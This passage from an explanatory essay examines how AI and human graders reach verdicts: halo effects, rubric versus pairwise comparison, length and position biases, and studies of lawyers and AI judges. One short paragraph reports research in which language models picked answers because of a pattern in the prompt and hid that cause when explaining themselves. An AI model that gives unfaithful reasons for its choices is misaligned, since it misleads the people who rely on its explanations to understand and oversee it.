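Shares from bad answers count as credit, and shares from good answers count as blame. The checks for the cause and for technical terms each have a credit of 1, but removing the first would let B pass, while removing the second would change no verdict, because A is also too long and the flawed answer also contains a false statement. The length check has a credit of 1/2 and a blame of 1, and removing it would let the good answer pass while the bad ones still failed.

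On the security reports, the generated checks had a total blame of 34, one for each correct report they rejected, while the researcher's checks had a total blame of 1. A low credit can be misleading because it may mean only that few of the labelled answers had the fault the check tests for. If Ruth's set had not included B, the check for the cause would have had no credit.

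## Whether graders' overall verdicts follow from their criteria and stated reasons

When a program adds up the points on the ice rubric, anyone can redo the sum and see how it led to the verdict. But many human and AI graders score several criteria, write some reasons and then give an overall verdict, with no written rule connecting it to the scores and reasons.

Suppose Ruth scores the elegant answer above the plodding one for memorability and below it for directness. She prefers the elegant answer overall and writes that its last sentence won her over. Her criterion scores account for her verdicts if someone who knew only the scores could work out which answers she prefers. Her stated reason is faithful if she would have liked the answer less without that sentence. She could pass one test and fail the other. If she decides which answer she likes and then fills in scores to match, her scores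 will account for her verdicts perfectly without having produced them.

### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike examined American army officers' ratings of aviation cadets. The officers had rated physique, intelligence, leadership and character separately, but the ratings tended to rise and fall together. Ratings of intelligence had a correlation of 0.31 with ratings of physique and 0.64 with ratings of character. Thorndike thought such correlations were too high and too even to reflect the cadets' actual qualities. He concluded that each officer's general impression of a cadet had influenced every rating, a bias psychologists call the halo effect.

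Correlations alone can't prove that an overall impression shapes ratings of particular qualities, because good qualities often do go together. A student who organizes an essay well may also spell well. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson avoided this problem in 1977 by controlling what the raters saw. They showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, who had a European accent and was warm in one film and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, accent and mannerisms appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group also mistook the direction of the influence. They reported that his accent and mannerisms had lowered their opinion of him, and that their opinion of him had not affected those ratings.

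*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) looks for a halo in the scores that 12 AI graders gave to 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. After allowing for each essay's quality, each grader's strictness and each criterion's difficulty, it checks whether the remaining differences rise and fall together across criteria, which would suggest a halo. When Sunkavalli compared AI and human scores on the same rubrics, no AI grader showed more halo than the more susceptible of the human raters. An earlier comparison had seemed to show at least as much halo in the AI graders as in trained human raters, but it set AI scores on the Portuguese rubric against human scores on an English one.

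Scoring each criterion in a separate request halved the halo effect. Rao and Callison-Burch used separate requests in their main experiments to avoid it. The effect may not disappear completely, since a grader scoring only accuracy still reads the whole answer.

### Predicting verdicts from five scores

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested how closely AI graders' overall verdicts follow their own scores on individual criteria. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests from a public chatbot site. The grader compared each response with one from a fixed baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each criterion it chose one of five options, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Its instructions were then to consider how much each criterion should count for the task, and to give an overall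 verdict on the same scale.

The researchers fitted this equation to each grader's results:

oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + β₂fᵢ₂ + β₃fᵢ₃ + β₄fᵢ₄ + β₅fᵢ₅ + εᵢ.

Here oᵢ is the verdict on comparison i, fᵢ₁ to fᵢ₅ are the five criterion scores, and εᵢ is the part of the verdict that the scores don't predict. The constant β₀ and the weights β₁ to β₅ take whatever values make the predictions closest. If ôᵢ is the predicted verdict and ō the average verdict, the share of the variance in verdicts that the scores explain is

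R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)².

A second version of the equation adds the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores, so it can represent simple interactions, such as style counting for more when an answer is correct. The table gives the variance that the better of the two versions left unexplained. "Reasoning" means the model wrote out its working first.

| Grader | Unexplained variance |
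|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The squares and products explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more than the plain weighted sum, so interactions between pairs of criteria were not the main thing missing.

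Feuer and colleagues also found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. They concluded that the graders could not tell the criteria apart, which would mean that the separate scores lack construct validity. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the table, because if all five scores reflect nearly the same impression, the verdict should reflect it too.

Both findings could be true of single comparisons, if a grader filled in all five scores from a first impression and then reached its verdict in some other way. But they may also describe different things. The percentages in the table concern single comparisons. Feuer and colleagues do not state plainly whether the correlations do too, or whether they concern scores for whole models. The difference matters a great deal. When the researchers fitted the benchmark's final ratings of whole models, using GPT-4o-mini as the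 grader, the criteria explained 99.8 percent of the variance. (With only about a dozen models and five weights to adjust, some of that close fit is automatic.)

Averaging can produce such a contrast. Suppose differences between models cause 10 percent of the variance in a grader's verdicts, and the criterion scores reflect those differences exactly. The other 90 percent comes from variation that is independent across requests and unrelated to the scores. Averaging over 500 requests reduces that 90 percent to 0.18 percent of the original variance. The criteria then explain 10/10.18, or 98 percent, of the variance in the models' averages, though they explain only 10 percent in single comparisons. Feuer and colleagues blame the method that turns verdicts into ratings for hiding the disorder in the verdicts, but plain averaging would hide most of it too.

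High correlations between scores for whole models could also arise without a halo effect. One set of models included both GPT-4 and OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that a competent grader would put near the bottom on correctness, completeness and style. When the researchers had graders judge criteria in separate runs, the scores changed dramatically but the ranking of models stayed largely the same. Real differences between the models would explain the stable ranking. The instructions also linked correctness and conciseness directly, by stating that short answers typically score higher on both.

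### Where the unexplained variance could come from

A program extracted the scores from each grader's text and recorded a tie when it couldn't find a score. For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, this happened to about 13 percent of criterion scores with one set of models and 17 percent with another. If the verdicts followed exactly from the scores and averaged out to a tie, losing the scores but not the verdicts for 15 percent of comparisons would leave only about 15 percent of the variance in verdicts unexplained. QwQ-32B provides a more direct test. Without reasoning, its failure rate was 5.2 percent with the first set of models and 0.8 percent with the second, but about 60 percent of the variance was unexplained with both.

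Coarse scales could matter more. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) examined four AI graders that scored responses from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The rubric described only levels 1, 3 and 5, and no grader gave a 2 or a 4 more than 3.4 percent of the time, so they were in effect using a three-point scale. If a grader's verdict follows from a weighted sum with a bell-shaped distribution, but the grader reports only "A is better", "tie" or "B is better", each a third of the time, the best straight-line prediction from that sum leaves 21 percent of the variance in its reported verdicts unexplained. If the grader never reports a tie and chooses A and B equally often, 36 percent is unexplained. Rounding could therefore account for most of the 26.2 percent unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, but could produce DeepSeek's 90 percent only if its verdicts were very lopsided.

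Some of the rest may be noise. In *The Granularity Gap*, about 15 percent of the variance in sycophancy scores arose because the same grader scored the same response differently on different occasions. Sunkavalli's essay graders were also fairly consistent. One or two readings by the same grader gave a dependability of at least 0.80, where 1 would mean perfectly repeatable scores. DeepSeek-R1-32B may have been much more erratic, but Feuer and colleagues report no repeated gradings of the same comparison to check this. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reuses their figures and treats the unexplained share as implicit bias. This goes too far, because a grader whose verdicts are partly random can be unreliable without being biased.

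Another possible explanation is that graders adjusted the weights to each task, as instructed, while the equation uses one set of weights for all 500 requests. If a grader put correctness first for a program and style first for a wedding speech, it would be following its instructions, but the equation would leave some of the variance in its verdicts unexplained. Anyone who accepts holism about reasons would expect a good grader to vary the weights in this way. Still, GPT-4o-mini had the same instructions as DeepSeek-R1-32B and followed a fixed formula much more closely. The results are good evidence that no fixed formula of this kind over the five scores could replace DeepSeek's verdicts, but much weaker evidence that those verdicts came from hidden criteria.

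### Which attributes predict newer graders' verdicts

All four of these graders are old by now. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, ran a similar test on 21 AI graders, including several from 2026. Each one chose the better response in 50,013 pairs. In separate requests, it also said which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humour, verbosity and correctness of the final answer. The researchers put every attribute question twice, with the responses in both orders, and kept an answer only if it stayed the same. They then fitted weights for each grader:

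probability of preferring A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇),

where dₖ is 1 if response A has more of attribute k, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the grader gave no consistent answer. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

For the 19 graders without a severe bias towards one position, this predicted about 82 percent of their verdicts on pairs not used in the fitting. That figure is on a different scale from the earlier results, which makes it look far better than them. If the two verdicts are equally common, predictions that are right 82 percent of the time have a correlation of about 0.64 with the verdicts. Since 0.64² is 0.41, roughly 59 percent of the variance would remain unexplained, about as much as for QwQ-32B.

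The result for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, apparently the same model as Feuer's DeepSeek-R1-32B, was also 82 percent. By this rough conversion, 87 attributes explain about 42 percent of the variance in its verdicts, compared with at most 29 percent for five scores. The two experiments used different response pairs and questions, so the extra attributes may not account for all of the difference.

The weights show which attributes best predict each grader's choices. For the examples below, Cao and colleagues used the majority's answers about the attributes for every grader, so the differences between graders can't come from seeing the responses differently.

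| Grader | Attributes with the largest positive weights |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Following instructions, strategy, correct final answer |
| Gemma-3-27B | Meeting constraints, strategy, empathy |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Formatting, empathy, strategy |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Calibrated confidence, following instructions, strategy |

Estimation error alone does not explain these differences. When the researchers fitted each grader's weights separately on two halves of the data, the two sets of weights agreed closely, with reliabilities from 0.91 to 0.99. The average correlation between the weights of two different graders was only 0.61. AI graders can therefore disagree as Ruth and Tom did over the ice answers, by giving different weights to the same features. In one case, the 19 graders split 8 to 11 over two answers about exercising at home. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and all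 18 that judged insight consistently found the first more insightful.

Cao and colleagues report that graders who preferred opposite responses still agreed on 85.9 percent of attribute comparisons. This overstates their agreement, because it counts only comparisons on which each grader gave the same answer in both orders, about 22 percent of the total. With just one order, graders agreed on 76.5 percent of attribute comparisons and 76.7 percent of verdicts. Agreement was also lower on some of the attributes that mattered most. Across all 21 graders, those with opposite verdicts agreed only 66 percent of the time about which final answer was more correct. Many of their disagreements were therefore about whether a response was right, and changing how much weight each attribute gets would not resolve them.

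A large weight doesn't prove that an attribute affected the verdict. Clarity and readability overlap, so the fitting may give one of them weight that belongs to the other. "Strategy" is also partly a term of praise, so a grader that already prefers a response may rate its strategy higher for that reason, just as the students disliked the accent of an instructor who had been cold. Cao and colleagues therefore describe the weights as a summary of the grader's behaviour, not its internal computation. Testing whether an attribute affects the verdict requires changing that attribute and checking whether the verdict changes.

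### Reasons people give for their choices

Nisbett and Wilson reported the best-known experiment of this kind in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977). They asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

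Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what causes their judgements. When asked for a reason, people work out what would plausibly cause such a judgement. Their answer can still be right, because the plausible cause is often the real one. For example, a reader who says that an essay's spelling mistakes annoyed them is probably correct.

Language models can give the same sort of explanation. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often when it was wrong, and hardly ever mentioned the pattern when justifying that answer.

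Giving reasons can also change the judgement itself. Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, and the rest filled in an unrelated questionnaire. The ratings of students who gave no reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who gave reasons. Wilson and Schooler proposed that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words, such as how thick a jam is, and then adjust their opinion to fit.

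The experiment was small, and students who disagreed with the experts were not necessarily wrong about which jam they liked. A later study by Wilson, Schooler and others used students' own satisfaction as the standard instead of expert opinion. Students who had analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it three weeks later than those who had not.

A separate Swedish team, led by Lars Hall and Petter Johansson, found further evidence that people can give reasons that did not produce their choice. In 2010 they asked supermarket customers to choose between two jams by taste or two teas by smell. They then secretly switched the samples, and asked the customers to taste or smell their supposed choice again and explain why they had chosen it. Customers noticed no more than a third of the switches. These studies support the same general conclusions as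 the originals, but do not repeat the same experiments.

The jam experiment suggests that asking an AI grader for reasons before its verdict may change the verdict as well as document it. In Feuer and colleagues' study, when graders wrote out their reasoning first, the share of variance in their verdicts explained by the criterion scores rose from 40 to about 48 percent for QwQ-32B and from roughly 10 to 29 percent for DeepSeek-R1-32B. This closer fit is not evidence that the verdicts were better.

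### Weakening a passage to test a reason

Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, tested the reasons that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, gives for its judgements of literature. The model first graded 30 texts, from famous novels to anonymous forum posts. In its reasoning, it often praised the better texts for their precise vocabulary and word choice.

Moëll then took passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell and weakened each in six ways. One version used simpler vocabulary (Morrison's "spiteful" became "mean"), and another replaced the author's voice with neutral, generic prose. DeepSeek R1 scored every version out of 10 in five separate runs, and a second model, QwQ, scored them in one run.

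| What Moëll weakened | Average loss, DeepSeek R1 | Average loss, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Rhythm | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the scores from both models the least, despite the praise for vocabulary in DeepSeek's reasoning. The averages hide large differences between authors. Removing the voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by only 0.4, while Fitzgerald's fell by 6.2 points when Moëll broke up his sentences. A single weight for voice would be badly wrong for both Woolf and Orwell.

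Moëll interprets the vocabulary result as a gap between the model's stated preferences and those its scores reveal. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Replacing a few words with common synonyms may be a smaller change than breaking up every sentence, and nobody measured whether the six changes were equally severe. Two of them overlap, since the rhythm and structure versions both split long sentences into short ones. No human readers scored the passages, and a plain word such as "mean" could still be precise, so a loss of 0.41 may be about right.

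Another problem is that some of the passages are famous. In the first part of the study, DeepSeek named the author or book in its reasoning about Morrison, García Márquez and Woolf, so it may have given the simplified versions credit for the originals. *Beloved* is still easy to recognize after a few words are changed, but it may not be after it is rewritten in neutral prose. Recognition alone could therefore make vocabulary look unimportant and voice look essential, a confound Moëll acknowledges. There were also only five passages, and repeating them five times shows how consistent DeepSeek's scores are but adds no evidence about other writing.

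A closer test would start from a verdict whose stated reason names particular words. The researcher would replace only those words, in a passage the model had not seen before, and have human readers judge how much worse the result was. If the readers found it clearly worse but the model's score barely changed, the stated reason would probably be unfaithful.

### Justifying a verdict without explaining it

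Suppose Ruth, like the shoppers, tends to prefer whatever comes last, and she read the elegant answer second. She says she prefers it because the bottle returns at the end. If the order caused her preference, her reason is unfaithful. But the bottle does return, and it helps a reader without a science background see the effect in a glass. Tom can check this and come to share her verdict, so her reason can justify the verdict even if it played no part in producing it.

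Ruth's stated reason doesn't explain why she reached the verdict, so it is a poor guide to what she will prefer next. If the author of the plodding answer adds a bottle at the beginning and the end, Ruth may still prefer whichever answer she reads second. Likewise, a student who corrects the fault an examiner named may get the same mark again. A developer can check for Ruth's habit by swapping the order of the answers, and test her stated reason by removing the bottle.

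Unfaithful reasons also need more scrutiny. If Ruth would have found something to praise in whichever answer came second, Tom learns little about the answer from her finding something. He has to judge how good her reason is and look for reasons on the other side, which Ruth may not have looked for.

A reason can also be faithful and still fail to justify the verdict. In *AesCanvas*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked AI models whether images suited a particular use, such as an advertisement or a commemoration. In one example, a model approves a mourning dress as festive evening wear because of its silhouette and material. The silhouette may well be fine, and it may be what led to the verdict, but it doesn't make a mourning dress suitable for a party. Models built to assess aesthetics were competitive with general models on some measures of written criticism, but each got fewer than 30 percent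 of the 301 verdicts on suitability right, while Claude Opus 5, a general model, got 92 percent right.

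## Whether rubrics or direct comparisons track quality better

The ice rubric gave the plodding and elegant answers the same perfect score, but a grader who reads them side by side may clearly prefer one. Either the rubric has missed something or the grader has responded to a difference that doesn't matter. Checking one method against the other wouldn't settle which, because it assumes that the other method measures quality correctly. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, point out that each method is a definition of quality, so neither can be the standard for judging the other.

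### Substitutes for a right answer

Many researchers look instead at how often graders agree. Rubrics and direct comparisons can both produce high agreement, but graders may agree because they all respond to something irrelevant. For example, two graders who always chose the longer answer would agree perfectly, even when it was worse.

An outside outcome is a better test of a grading method if the outcome depends mostly on quality. In mathematics, a researcher can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and see which the grader prefers. Yang and colleagues doubt that legal work has such an outcome. Bad facts or clearly favourable law can decide a case regardless of the brief's quality, so a grading method that predicted the winner might be detecting the strength of the case instead of the quality of the brief.

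Researchers can also create the difference in quality themselves, as Moëll did by weakening passages of literature, so that they know which version is supposed to be better. But if a prompt meant to produce worse answers only produces shorter ones, a grader who sees no loss of quality may be right.

### The case from education

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed that people distinguish two things more reliably than they assign a value to one thing alone. Suppose Ruth gives the plodding answer 5 and the elegant answer 6, while Tom, who is more generous, gives them 7 and 8. Their scores for each answer differ by two points, but they agree about which is better. A comparison records only which answer is better, so differences in strictness can't distort it.

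In 2012, Alastair Pollitt, a researcher on examinations, described a way to mark schoolwork by direct comparison. Examiners repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work, and a program turns their choices into a scale, using the results so far to decide which pairs to show next. According to Yang and colleagues, later research found that comparisons can reduce the unreliability of rubric marks for essays and are less demanding for markers.

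Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, criticized grading against criteria fixed in advance. A teacher who does this selects a few criteria from the many that could matter, so a student's work may have a merit that nobody listed. The total score may then disagree with the marker's overall impression, and the criteria don't settle which should decide the grade. Suppose a marker thinks the elegant ice answer deserves more than the plodding one, but their rubric scores are equal. The marker could leave the scores alone, raise one to fit the impression, or disregard the rubric, so markers who agree about both answers could still grade them differently.

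This objection is strongest against a short rubric that a teacher uses for every essay, and weaker against one written for a single request with sample answers at hand. A total that conflicts with the overall impression may still be right, since the impression might come from a single striking sentence. Comparisons can be indeterminate too, since Ruth and Tom preferred different ice answers after agreeing on every score.

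### Lawyers using both methods

Yang and colleagues tested the two methods on 30 legal tasks from a collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. One task was to make a contract clause more favourable to the client, and another was to draft questions for prospective jurors. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 answers at each of three quality levels. The instructions for each answer set the same level ("excellent", "good" or "intermediate") for six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance.

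The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with a rubric or compared the three possible pairs. Lawyers alternated between the methods and never used both on the same task. Legal experts wrote the rubrics, which awarded points for structure, style and substance and deducted points for faults such as invented facts.

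| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the higher level won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For the rubrics, an answer "won" a pair if the same lawyer gave it a higher total, and a tie counted as half a win.

The rank correlations come from combining all the lawyers' judgements on a task. For rubrics, Yang and colleagues averaged the scores at each level. For comparisons, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It gives each level *q* a strength θ, and the probability that level *q* beats level *r* is

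exp(θ_q) / (exp(θ_q) + exp(θ_r)).

A program finds the strengths that best fit the recorded choices. Only differences between strengths affect the probabilities, so the researchers fix the scale by making the strengths add up to zero. If X beats Y twice as often as it loses, and Y does the same against Z, the model predicts X will beat Z four times as often as it loses, or in 80 percent of comparisons. This assumes a single scale can represent the choices. If X, Y and Z form a cycle like the one majority voting produced, and the margins are equal, the model gives all three the same strength, so the strengths don't show the cycle.

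The model can estimate strengths even if not every pair is compared, which saves time when there are many answers. With three answers, there are three scores to give or three pairs to compare, so comparing took less than half as long. With 20 answers there are 190 pairs, and at the median times comparing them all would take about six hours, against just over an hour and a half for scoring. Comparing would be faster only if each answer appeared in fewer than about five comparisons.

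### How 0.669 becomes 0.908

The gap between 0.908 and 0.150 looks enormous partly because a rank correlation over three items is very coarse. Without ties, the correlation is 1 − Σd²/4, where *d* is the difference between a level's intended rank and the rank it received, and it can take only four values.

| Order of the three levels | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The intended order | 1 |
| One neighbouring pair swapped | 0.5 |
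| Best level last, or worst level first, with the other two in order | −0.5 |
| Completely reversed | −1 |

An average of 0.908 over 30 tasks is about what would result if 24 or 25 tasks had the intended order and the rest had one neighbouring pair swapped. Random orders would average 0. The rubrics ranked any two levels correctly on 53 to 60 percent of tasks, which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few tasks.

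Combining many judgements also magnifies a small advantage. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on a task. If each of 17 lawyers independently chooses the higher level with probability 0.669, the majority chooses it with probability 0.93. If each chooses it with probability 0.542, the majority does so with probability 0.64. The gap grows from 13 percentage points for one lawyer to 29 for the group. The first row of the earlier table is therefore the better guide to how reliable a single judgement is, and the second is relevant to someone who can use many graders.

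Adding graders doesn't always help. Yang and colleagues explain that averaging rubric scores removes the graders' random errors but not faults in the rubric itself. If a rubric gives equal credit to a good answer and an excellent one, the two will still tie after averaging scores from a thousand careful lawyers.

### Length, ties and deductions

In 99.3 percent of the comparisons, the answer from the higher level was also the longer one. To test how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons with the excellent answer unchanged and the weaker one rewritten by Claude. The weaker answer was now longer than the excellent one by as many words as it had been shorter. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3 percent to 43.7 percent.

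Let L be the advantage that comes from being longer and Q the advantage from everything else. If being shorter hurts exactly as much as being longer helps, then

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L and 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L.

Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about 66 percent of the excellent answers' original advantage over chance was associated with length, though the data are compatible with anything from 43 to 94 percent.

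Some of this may be legitimate, because a longer legal analysis can cover more exceptions, and rewriting the weaker answers may have improved them in other ways. The lawyers also weren't simply choosing the longer answer, or they would have matched the intended order almost every time. But the calculation implies that the excellent answers would have won only 57 percent of comparisons between answers of equal length, which isn't far above the rubrics' 54.2 percent for the full set. Nobody scored the rewritten answers with the rubrics, so it is unclear how much of the advantage of direct comparison would remain if the answers were equally long.

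The rubrics failed for a different reason. Most of their criteria did not separate answers from different levels. Yang and colleagues compared the scores of two such answers on each criterion that awards points, and found that the scores were equal about three quarters of the time. An excellent answer got more points than an intermediate one on 14.1 percent of the criteria and fewer on 10.5 percent.

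One possible cause is that the rubrics were not written for this experiment or its six dimensions. But the researchers examined five of the rubrics and found that 67 of the 84 items concerned one of the six, mostly completeness. Rubrics that mostly test completeness could still be a poor match for other dimensions, such as nuance. Rubrics written for the six dimensions would be a fairer test, which anyone could run on the published answers.

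Deductions caused a further problem when an AI model, GPT-5.4, did the grading. On average, it awarded more points to the excellent answers than to the intermediate ones (10.3 versus 9.4), but it also deducted more (3.0 versus 1.9), so the net score fell slightly, from 7.5 to 7.3. Without the deductions, the excellent answers outscored the intermediate ones on 83 percent of tasks instead of 37 percent. If GPT-5.4 was right to deduct those points, the excellent answers contained more faults, and the intended order does not fully reflect the answers' quality. Removing deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

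The lawyers' choices raise a similar doubt. Those with at least 20 years' experience preferred the higher level in only 55.7 percent of comparisons, compared with 74.3 percent for those with four to seven years. The most experienced group had only seven lawyers, but they may have cared about something other than the six dimensions.

All eight AI graders in the study also followed the intended order more closely when comparing outputs directly than when scoring them with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the higher level in 89 percent of direct comparisons, but in 46.5 percent of the pairs it scored with rubrics. Since the higher level was nearly always longer, a grader that strongly preferred longer outputs would also have looked accurate.

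### Using criteria to compare

The lawyers compared answers side by side and gave an overall judgement, but when they used a rubric, they scored one answer at a time on separate criteria. Either difference could explain the results. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) tested a combination, in which an AI grader applies each criterion to both outputs at once.

In each of 3,785 cases, the graders had to predict which of two computer programs people had preferred, or whether people had called it a tie. The programs included web pages and games, so the preference often depended on more than whether the code worked. The grader in these results is Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a 2025 model.

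| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| One overall verdict on the pair | 60.4% |
| Criteria scored separately for each program, five methods | 48.1–55.0% |
| Criteria applied to the pair | 61.8% |
| Overall verdict, with guidance from earlier human choices | 64.4% |
| Full method, with criteria and the same kind of guidance | 66.3% |

The best of the five separate methods was a version of Recursive Rubric Decomposition, and applying its criteria to pairs raised its accuracy by 6.8 points. The grader marked each criterion as favouring one program, tied, or impossible to judge from the evidence. Comparing the pair in this way can reveal a difference that a yes-or-no check misses. For example, both ice answers pass "Leaves no technical term unexplained", but a grader comparing them on that criterion might prefer the one that uses almost no technical terms.

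The gain may not come entirely from judging the programs in pairs, because the new procedure also combines the results on the criteria differently. A language model weighs them, whereas the old procedure compared weighted totals. The criteria also add little, since applying them to the pair did only 1.4 points better than asking the grader which program was better overall.

The full method also splits criteria on which the programs tie, discards results that change when the programs swap places, and gives the grader written guidance about what people tend to value. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the guidance after studying cases in a separate part of the data where the grader's choices differed from people's. Adding guidance to the overall verdict produced 4 of the full method's 5.9 points of improvement. These results suggest that seeing both programs together and knowing what people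 want from them matter more than splitting the verdict into criteria.

Criteria can still help an unsure grader. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, had eight AI graders judge each of 885 pairs ten times, five times in each order. They then gave each grader a checklist only for pairs on which its ten verdicts varied enough. They tried checklists from six methods with each grader, and this selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of grader and method. For six of the eight graders, comparing pairs without any checklist gave the lowest accuracy. Selective use made no significant difference when graders scored single responses from 1 to 5. The graders were GPT-4o and smaller models, and stronger models may need checklists less.

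Furuhashi and colleagues also looked for checklist items that made one grader's scores agree less with human scores. A person who read these items found most of them reasonable, and many matched items that people had written for the same task. The items may have predicted the human scores poorly because the humans disagreed with each other. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones.

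### When the winner depends on the grader

Graders who compare outputs directly don't need written weights for each quality, but they still have to decide how much each one counts. Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, collected photographs that people had posted on a Reddit forum for criticism. Four AI graders saw each photograph with two critiques, one by a person and one by a model, and chose the critique they judged more useful to the photographer. The table gives the percentage of 100 pairs in which each grader preferred the model's critique.

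| Critiques by | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73 | 39 | 11 | 11 |
| InternVL3-8B | 81 | 38 | 12 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 85 |

All four graders preferred critiques by the two strongest models to those by people, but they disagreed about the two small models. A researcher who used only GPT-4o as a grader would conclude that the small models critique photographs better than people do, and one who used only Claude Opus 5 would conclude the opposite.

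The graders largely agreed on how similar two critiques were in substance. For 98 percent of critique pairs, any two graders' scores were within one point of each other on a five-point scale. Ghiasvand and colleagues infer that the graders read the critiques in the same way but valued them differently. That is plausible, though two graders could agree that a pair of critiques had little in common and still disagree about which was more accurate. No photographers or other people judged which critique was more useful, so the experiment can't show which grader was right about the small models.

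Length also affected these preferences. The models' critiques averaged 101 to 151 words, while people's averaged 54. When the researchers asked the models for 30 to 60 words instead of 50 to 150, each grader's preference for the models' critiques fell by 6 to 19 percentage points. The shorter critiques may also have left out useful advice.

### Position effects

Graders who see two answers together may favour one position, an error that separate scoring avoids. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured this bias in 21 AI graders by showing them pairs of answers in both orders. If position had no effect, each position would win half the time. The share differed from half by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, where one position won about 69 percent of the time.

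This average can miss errors that cancel out. A grader who leans towards the first answer on some pairs and the second on others might average exactly half. Counting how often the verdict changes when the answers swap places reveals more. Among the 16 graders that Norman and colleagues tested this way, the verdict changed on a median of 9 percent of pairs on one benchmark and 17 percent on a harder one.

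Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal a model's bias towards one position. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when it judged the same pairs again, with a reliability of 0.992, because it kept favouring the same position. A developer can have the model judge each pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict, but this doubles the number of judgements.

Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of a preference for length. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every grader. This contradicts the other experiments less directly than it seems to, because the correlation does not hold quality constant. If the shorter answers in the set were often better, a preference for long answers could go unnoticed. Yang and colleagues and Ghiasvand and colleagues tested for the preference more directly by changing the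 length of the outputs, though this may have changed their quality as well. Norman and colleagues' audit also used only one wording of the instructions and switched off the reasoning that some models write before answering.

### What a comparison leaves out

In the earlier example, answer A explained why ice floats in 260 words full of unexplained terms, and answer B described icebergs without giving the reason they float. If every grader prefers A, the comparisons show that A is better than B, but they don't show that neither is a good answer to the request. Bradley-Terry strengths have the same limitation because they add up to zero for any set of answers, so twenty terrible answers could have the same strengths as twenty excellent ones.

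A developer can add a standard to direct comparisons by including an answer that is just good enough and accepting only answers that beat it, but someone first has to decide by other means that this answer is good enough. A rubric total doesn't automatically show whether an answer is good enough either, since physicians' answers met only about a third of the criteria on one medical benchmark. But whether an answer meets a criterion such as "States the correct cause" doesn't depend on the other answers in the batch.

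A comparison also doesn't show why one answer won. As with a scorecard that reads only "elegant", Tom can't use it to decide what to look for when he rereads the answer, and whoever wrote the losing answer can't use it to decide what to fix. From HealthBench's separate scores, Google could learn that omissions were a bigger problem than errors in its health summaries. It could not have learned this from a result showing only that people preferred a doctor's reply in 60 percent of comparisons. Comparing the answers on one criterion at a time, as Li and colleagues did, recovers part of this information. If the elegant ice answer wins on memorability and loses on directness, its writer has some idea what to change. But these results are relative as well, and an answer can win on directness just because the other one is even less direct.

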